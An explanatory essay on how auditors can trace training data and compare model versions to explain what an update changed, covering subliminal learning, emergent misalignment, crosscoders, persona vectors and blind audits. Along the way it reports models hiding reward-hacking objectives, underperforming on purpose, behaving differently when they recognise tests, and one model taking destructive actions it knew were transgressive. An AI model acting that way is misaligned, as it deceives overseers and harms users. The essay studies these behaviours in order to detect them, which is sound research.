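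Small changes to a copied text can hide its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on fragments of seven tokens but poorly on those longer than 15, because each new name broke the match. The remaining matches were so short that they occurred in many documents, and the true source no longer ranked first.

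This kind of search requires the complete training data. The Allen Institute can offer such a search for its OLMo models because it publishes their data, and others could do the same for the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, a public dataset. Published weights are not enough. Google, for example, publishes the weights of its Gemma models but not the text it trained them on.

OpenAI and Anthropic publish neither the weights nor the training data of the main models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Either company could search its own data and show users the results, but those results might include copyrighted books or another person's private chat. A company could avoid the privacy problem by letting users search only their own conversations, if it could still tell which ones were theirs.

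### What people's ratings teach

Tracing single examples is less useful when a behaviour comes from a pattern across thousands of ratings. A thumbs-up for one flattering reply may look reasonable, and the problem is visible only if raters consistently prefer flattery. Some researchers therefore try to describe what a whole set of preferences rewards.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) turns people's choices between replies into short written principles. AI annotators then test how well the principles account for the choices, and people can read the principles to look for biases. *What's in my human feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) similarly learns readable descriptions of preference data. *From Weights to Words* (2026) puts what a preference model has inferred into ordinary language, so that people can edit it.

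Suppose a company has 10,000 pairs of replies in which one reply agrees with the user and the other doesn't. If users chose the agreeing reply in 60% of the pairs, that alone would not be worrying, because they may often have been right. But if they also chose it in 55% of the pairs where they were wrong, the company would know that training on these choices could reward false agreement.

A check like this might have warned OpenAI about the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings it used for the GPT-4o update in April 2025. It needs the replies and ratings but not the model's weights, so a company could let an auditor run it without sharing the model. But it describes only what the data rewards. Other parts of training may cancel or strengthen a preference, so the developer still has to test the finished model.

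### Traits that pass through unrelated data

All these approaches become harder to use if the data that causes a behaviour appears to have nothing to do with it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment:

1. The researchers told one model, the teacher, that it was obsessed with cats.
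2. They had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982".
3. They fine-tuned another model, the student, on the numbers, which contained no explicit mention of cats.
4. They asked the student about its favourite animal.

The student sometimes gave replies such as "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" The effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

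Cloud and colleagues explained the effect by the weights that the teacher and student had in common at the start. In a simplified version of the argument, the teacher's weights differ from the student's by a small amount Δ, which carries the love of cats. On the number sequences, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J is a table of how each output responds to each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference between the outputs, its first step is proportional to JᵀJΔ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The overlap between that step and Δ is

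Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

Because a square can't be negative, imitating the teacher on any subject moves the student closer to the teacher or, at worst, leaves it no closer. This argument doesn't apply if the two models start from unrelated weights, and Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between independently initialised models.

Later work suggests that a shared starting point makes the effect much stronger but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small students under different settings and compared them with students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher. They counted how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any comparison student did.

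| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison | Typical increase among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Pythia models with the same initial weights but a different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Pythia models with different initial weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

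Even the smallest of these shares was well above chance. Tang and colleagues were looking for any sign of transfer across a wide range of settings, so the percentages don't show how often it would happen in ordinary training. They also found the effect when they trained all of a model's weights, which counts against the claim that it results only from Low-Rank Adaptation.

Part of the signal can be simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that matched the original frequencies. This kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites a possible reason, which is that a model can link an animal's name with particular numbers, so making "owl" more likely also makes "087" more likely. Other research it cites found that most of the effect depends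 on a few positions where teachers with different traits would choose different tokens.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) notes that the effect can be fragile, and a preference for cats is harmless. But an auditor who read the number sequences would see nothing wrong with them, and a search for "cat" would find nothing. An influence function compares gradients rather than subject matter, so in principle it could give the sequences a high score. The auditor might still dismiss that score as an error, particularly since the effect comes from thousands of sequences that each contribute very little.

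Records of where the data came from would help more. If the auditor knew that one model had written all the sequences, she could test that model for unusual preferences. Such records matter for commercial assistants too, since OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra partly on text from its older models.

### What a user could learn about her own data

A user who wants to know how her conversations affected a model could be asking several questions, each of which needs different access.

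| Question | Method | What the investigator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Do my words appear in the training data? | Text search | The training data |
| Did my conversations change this reply? | An influence function or MAGIC | The weights, the training data and a record of which conversations are hers; for MAGIC, also the details of every training step |
| Did users' conversations as a whole change the model? | Retraining without them | The data, the training software and enough computing power |
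| What do users' ratings reward? | Analysis of preference data | The ratings and the replies they refer to |

Ordinary users of ChatGPT or Claude have none of this access. Even the company might be unable to answer the second question if it had unlinked her conversations from her account before training.

Even if the effect of one user's conversations on a reply could be measured, it would probably be tiny. Suppose that leaving out her conversations would change the log probability of the reply by 0.001, and that random choices in training typically change it by 0.05. Confirming the effect by retraining would take about 39,000 runs with her data and as many without it. MAGIC avoids this noise by fixing the random choices, but its result then applies only to that one run. The effect could be larger if she had written something rare. If the model produced a nickname she had invented for a local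 hill, the nickname almost certainly came from her, though a text search of the training data would confirm this with less computation.

Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistakes in attribution could also lead to unfair payments, unjustified blame or the removal of the wrong data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the effects of removing training examples or changing their weight. A company that used these estimates to choose which conversations to delete might delete harmless ones and leave the model's unwanted behaviour in place.

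A company can't retrain its model to measure each user's influence, but measuring the effect of a group of data is more practical. For example, it could repeat one stage of fine-tuning without any thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings and compare the result with the original model. OpenAI had no such experiment when it named these ratings as a likely cause of GPT-4o's flattery. A few extra runs with and without the ratings could have shown how much of the change they caused.

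## Finding out what an update changed inside a model

An auditor who can't see a company's training data can still learn a good deal by comparing the model before and after an update. Researchers call this model diffing, after the "diff" programs that show software engineers which lines of code have changed. Auditors compare the text the two versions write and the activations they compute. A list of changed weights would be of little use, because training can alter billions of them slightly and no single weight corresponds to a behaviour.

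Suppose an auditor holds the checkpoints from before and after an update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic. The work has four steps:

1. Give both versions the same prompts and look for consistent differences in the replies.
2. Run the same texts through both versions and record the activations.
3. Pick out the largest or most consistent differences in activations and describe each in words, such as "agreeing with the user".
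4. Test each description by intervention. If the auditor has found what makes the new version agree more, adding that difference to the old version should make it more agreeable, and removing it from the new version should reverse the change.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) suggests, as a hypothetical case, that model diffing could have flagged GPT-4o's flattery before the update reached the public.

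### Comparing replies

The first step is to compare the two versions' replies to the same prompts, which needs only black-box access. Tests of token probabilities can show that a model has changed, while this comparison tries to describe how. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model noted how each pair of replies differed. Software then grouped similar notes, and a language model summed up each group as a hypothesis, such as "the preview version uses more tables".

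The researchers then checked the hypotheses on 500 new prompts. They measured how often a difference appeared and, when it did, how often it went in the predicted direction. They confirmed two previously undocumented changes by counting. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview version's replies, up from 0.7%, and formatted equations in 11.1%, up from 5.2%.

The method did worse on a Gemma model that other researchers had fine-tuned to assume its user was a woman. It detected that the replies had become shorter and less detailed, a side effect of the fine-tuning, but it missed the gender assumption. Few of the prompts were likely to bring out that assumption. Kempf and colleagues think access to the activations could plausibly have exposed it, much as probes revealed a chatbot's assumptions about its users in the dashboard study.

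### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model for one task can also change its behaviour elsewhere, so testing it only on that task can miss some of the changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

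Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) reproduced the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* by training models on bad advice about health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They asked a model trained on incorrect car advice for ten quick ways to make money, and its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. A test of the model's car advice would have revealed mistakes about cars but not this behavior. Models trained on correct advice did not show the effect.

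When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on bad examples written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. They also reversed the effect of training on insecure code by fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples.

*"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) reports that narrow fine-tuning significantly changed models' scores on tests of personality, empathy and moral decisions.

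Subliminal learning can pass on misalignment as well as harmless preferences. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it write sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned.

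### Average differences in activations

The simplest way to compare two versions internally is to subtract one set of activations from the other. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 random passages of web text through models from before and after fine-tuning. For each of the first five tokens, they computed

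δ = average of (h_new − h_old)

where h is the list of activations in the model's middle layer.

Suppose a model has only two activations, and fine-tuning changes them by (0.5, 0.3), (0.6, −0.4) and (0.4, 0.1) on three passages. The average change is (0.5, 0). The changes to the second activation depended on the passage and cancelled out, leaving the shift that fine-tuning adds to the first activation whatever the model reads.

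The researchers interpreted δ mainly with two methods, Patchscope and steering. Patchscope inserts δ into the model's activations at the end of a prompt about repeating words, then records which words the model then assigns high probability. Steering adds a multiple of δ to the activations while the model generates text. One of the test models had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning. Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and steering put cats into a joke about a barista and a physicist. An auditor could not have found this preference by reading the training data.

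To measure how much this helps, the researchers had GPT-5, as an auditor, try to work out how 33 models had been fine-tuned. Twenty of the models had learned false facts, six were emergently misaligned, six hid a word in a guessing game, and one was the cat model. A second language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant the auditor had the broad subject right, and higher grades required details.

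| What the auditor had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation results and no questions | 82% of models | 24% |
| Activation results and five questions | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary replies and fifty questions | 39% | 1% |

All the auditors could compare the old and new versions, so the advantage came from the activations. But the test models were unusually easy to audit because each had learned from examples that shared a theme. The researchers suspect that δ is a form of overfitting, in which the model brings up the theme whatever text it is given. When they removed δ from the activations, the models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text.

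Mixing other text into the training data weakened these traces. Adding one web passage for every ten fine-tuning documents reduced them substantially, and when there were as many web passages as documents, no auditor averaged a grade above 2. The kind of broad training that turns a pretrained model into a chatbot left few or no detectable traces. An ordinary update to ChatGPT or Claude probably draws on many kinds of data, so its average difference might reveal very little.

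### One dictionary for two models

An average combines all the changes into one list of numbers per token position. Researchers can separate them with a crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024. It extends the sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into features, to two models at once. Both models share one dictionary of features, but each feature has a separate direction in each model.

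Let fⱼ be how strongly feature j is active on a text, aⱼ its direction in the old model and bⱼ its direction in the new one. Leaving out some constants, the original version learns these by minimising

|h_old − Σ fⱼaⱼ|² + |h_new − Σ fⱼbⱼ|² + λ Σ fⱼ(|aⱼ| + |bⱼ|)

The first two terms measure how badly the features reconstruct each model's activations. The third penalizes the crosscoder for using many features at once, and λ sets the size of the penalty. If training shrinks aⱼ to zero but not bⱼ, feature j appears to exist only in the new model, and an auditor might conclude that the update created it.

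Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that this conclusion is often false, for two reasons.

The penalty can make a feature look absent from the old model when it is only weaker there. Suppose a feature with strength 1 contributes 2 units to the new model's activations and 0.2 to the old model's, and λ is 0.5. Keeping the old model's direction at length 0.2 adds 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 in penalty, while dropping it adds only 0.2² = 0.04 in reconstruction error, so training drops it. The best length for the new model's direction is 1.75, so that one stays. The feature then appears to be new, though it contributed a tenth as much to the old model's activations.

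The penalty is also the same for one feature with directions in both models as for two features, one for each model, that are active on the same texts. The crosscoder can therefore list a single concept twice, once as lost and once as new. The researchers found pairs of supposedly exclusive features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

The researchers tested for this problem on the pretrained and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as chat-only, but most of them failed a check that they were absent from the pretrained version. The researchers then switched to BatchTopK, a rule that drops the penalty on length and keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features in each batch of text. Under this rule, listing a concept twice wastes limited places, and nothing pushes a weak direction to zero. Most of the features that this crosscoder labelled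 as chat-only passed the check, including features for refusing harmful requests and for noticing that a user had stated something false.

The researchers added chat features to the pretrained model's activations and passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the gap between the resulting next-token probabilities and the chat model's own. Near the start of a reply, adding the half of the features that BatchTopK ranked as most specific to chat closed 50% of the gap, while adding the other half closed 6%. Adding every feature in the dictionary closed 78% of the gap near the start, but only 59% over whole replies. The parts of the activations that the dictionary failed to reconstruct therefore still contained much of the difference in behaviour. The method also could not distinguish a new feature from an old one that had begun to respond to different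 texts.

Comparing versions becomes harder if the company replaces the model's whole design. Jiralerspong and Bricken built a crosscoder for this case that reserves some features for each model and shares the rest between them. They compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek model. In Qwen, they found a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and they found one for American exceptionalism in Llama.

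Earlier research had led the researchers to expect political features, but not the feature in GPT-OSS that controlled refusals over copyright. When they strengthened it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Most of the features exclusive to one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so the researchers recommend using the method to find leads and then testing each one. Results also varied between training runs. The broad Chinese feature appeared in all five runs, the American one in four, and narrower Chinese ones in two or three.

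### The features behind emergent misalignment

Wang and colleagues followed a similar procedure to find out why fine-tuning GPT-4o on bad advice about one subject made it malicious on others. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on the original model's activations, then ran the original and fine-tuned models on 44 questions that might elicit misaligned replies. They selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most and steered the original model with each one. Ten controlled misalignment especially well.

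The most effective feature was one the researchers called a "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. These tests are much better evidence that the feature causes misalignment than a rise in its activity, which could be a by-product of fine-tuning. The feature also distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, sometimes before the models' replies showed a problem.

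Other models have since shown a similar pattern. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) produced misaligned replies in four models, at rates of 16.67% to 35%. Only 7% to 27% of features shifted, and a small fraction of those accounted for most of the change. The features that became more active included ones for sarcasm, manipulation, role-play and attempts to get around a model's restrictions.

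Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour they wanted to explain and had prompts that brought it out. An auditor checking an ordinary update may not know which behaviour to look for or have prompts that reveal it. The method can explain a known change well but still miss one that none of the prompts bring out.

### Persona vectors

An auditor who wants to monitor particular traits can choose them in advance. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed persona vectors for this in 2025. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can extract one from a description of the trait in ordinary language. For sycophancy, it could work like this:

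1. A language model writes questions and two opposite sets of instructions, one asking for flattery and the other for candour.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both sets, and a judge discards replies that don't match the instructions.
3. The software averages the activations for each group and subtracts the candid average from the flattering one.

The result is a direction v, which researchers can use for steering. To see whether training has moved the model along it, they run the same questions on successive checkpoints and compute

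shift = (average h_after − average h_before) · v / |v|

Suppose the direction v is (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1, and the average activations move from (1, 2) to (1.5, 2.5). The shift along v is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7. If the original model's replies typically vary by 1.4 along v, the average has moved by half that amount.

The comparison assumes that v means the same thing in both versions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) partly supports this, because vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model. But some traits are hard to measure. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) reports that the standard procedure couldn't extract certain directions, although researchers recovered one from a related fine-tuned model.

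Before attributing a shift to a particular set of conversations, an auditor should also compare the update with a control run on neutral data, because fine-tuning on neutral data can shift a model's preferences too. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' preferences for animals changed, often irregularly, after fine-tuning on data with no intended preference for any animal. Preferences for the animals a model had favoured most at the start fluctuated most.

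Developers can also use persona vectors to screen data before training. They run candidate answers through the current model, measure its activations along the sycophancy vector, and compare these with its activations on a second set of answers to the same questions. If one set scores much higher, they can inspect it or leave it out.

*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) tested such screening with eight trait directions in Qwen3.6-27B, on two training sets that taught the same false facts in different ways. Each direction had perfectly separated examples of its trait in an earlier check. Only sycophancy differed consistently between the two sets across the facts, and it could not be treated as a clean sign of misalignment. The set that scored higher for sycophancy scored lower on "evil" and "callousness" for three of the facts. Such screening also gives no warning of traits it does not include.

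### Searching for a hidden objective

In these experiments the researchers usually knew what they had changed. A blind audit is more realistic because the auditors have to find out. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit errors in its reward and to conceal that objective. They then had four teams investigate the model without knowing the objective, and three teams found it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount this result in *AuditBench* and contrast it with a later exercise by Taylor and colleagues, in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

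People can't repeat a blind audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri and colleagues used a program running on Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. They gave it 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as deferring to users who were wrong or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They had trained each model on either sample conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train it not to confess. The program investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each investigation and succeeded if any of them was right.

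| Tools | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and many unfinished texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and many openings from which the model writes a user's message | 53.2% |
| Chat and many replies that begin with words the auditor chose | 51.6% |
| Chat and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools that used a second language model to generate a wide variety of inputs. Without the second model, the program used the same techniques poorly and did no better than with ordinary chat. White-box tools helped with some models. For instance, the program found one model's hidden opposition to AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with ordinary chat, 8 with a sparse autoencoder (a white-box tool), and 15 with either of two black-box tools.

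This differs from the results for average activation differences, where access to activations helped enormously. That may be because none of the white-box tools in *AuditBench* compared the model with its original version. They examined only the finished model's activations, where an implanted behaviour is one feature among a great many. Comparing the two versions removes most of what they have in common. *AuditBench* is therefore weak evidence against model diffing, but it does show that access to activations won't make up for a poor investigation. For example, steering models towards honesty made them admit to faults they didn't have, and the program followed those false leads.

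The training method affected audit success as much as the tools did. The hardest models to audit were those trained on sample conversations and then with the stronger method of preventing confession. Audits of these models had an average success rate of 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A company can't know in advance which of these test models its next update will resemble.

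### What Anthropic reports before release

Some companies compare versions of a model internally before release and describe the work in system cards, the reports they publish on a model's abilities and safety tests. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing to track how, during training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to show signs of recognising tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use, so a good score could be misleading.

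Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 has a section on "white-box model diffing" and covers audits in which the company inhibited the model's internal representations of being evaluated. In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic compared the model's behaviour with that of earlier Claude models and also reported on its internals. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and the analyses indicated that it recognised these actions as transgressive at the time, which a user could not have established from the replies alone.

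Anthropic decides which of these analyses to run and publish, and outsiders can't repeat them without the checkpoints. The cards describe models at release, so a user who notices a change between releases can't assume the company has made the same comparison for that change.

### Whether this gives users transparency

Model diffing is useful for transparency because it can reveal changes nobody thought to test for, such as the copyright feature in GPT-OSS. But a list of confirmed differences may be incomplete. Minder and colleagues' best crosscoder left about 41% of the gap between the two Gemma models unexplained over whole replies.

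A real difference may also give users no information they can act on. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) compared six pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions and found that the tuned ones settled on their next token in later layers. The result held up under several checks, but users can't tell from it how the models' replies will differ.

Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that auditors should use the method to find leads, alongside behavioural tests, because missing a dangerous change is worse than investigating a harmless one. That is reasonable as long as a company reports what it found, but it would not justify telling users that an update is safe just because the comparison found nothing.

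Researchers can mislabel the differences they find. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) tested whether trait directions matched what replies did. The "impolite" direction separated contemptuous replies from others almost perfectly (ROC AUC 0.98). But the "sycophantic" direction was little better than guessing (0.57) at separating replies that firmly disagreed with the user from those that didn't disagree at all. A company that reported a fall along that direction as "less flattery" might be misinforming its users. Intervention can expose some bad labels, as can counting how often each version of the model agrees with a false statement.

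Most of the evidence also comes from models that researchers changed deliberately and narrowly. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this may make their models easier to audit than models in which a problem emerges more diffusely. There have been discoveries in real models, but GPT-OSS and the DeepSeek model came from different companies, and Kempf and colleagues found the changes in Gemini from its replies alone. Comparing two versions of the same large assistant is closer to what users need, but in preliminary tests, Jiralerspong and Bricken's crosscoder had trouble when one model was a fine-tuned version of the other.

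Outsiders can rarely compare two versions of a model unless its weights are public, and users of ChatGPT or Claude don't have the weights of either version. A company could let an auditor run the comparison on the company's computers. The average-difference method needs only random web text, so it wouldn't expose anyone's conversations or the training data. The company would have to keep the old checkpoint, and the auditor would have to confirm that both checkpoints were the versions people had used. Even then, the comparison would cover only the weights, so it would not have revealed the changes that made Claude Code worse in the spring of 2026.

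Users can benefit from an audit without seeing activations. If the auditor confirmed that a new version gave in more often when users objected to a correct answer, the company could publish how often each version did this, along with some of the test questions so people could try them themselves.
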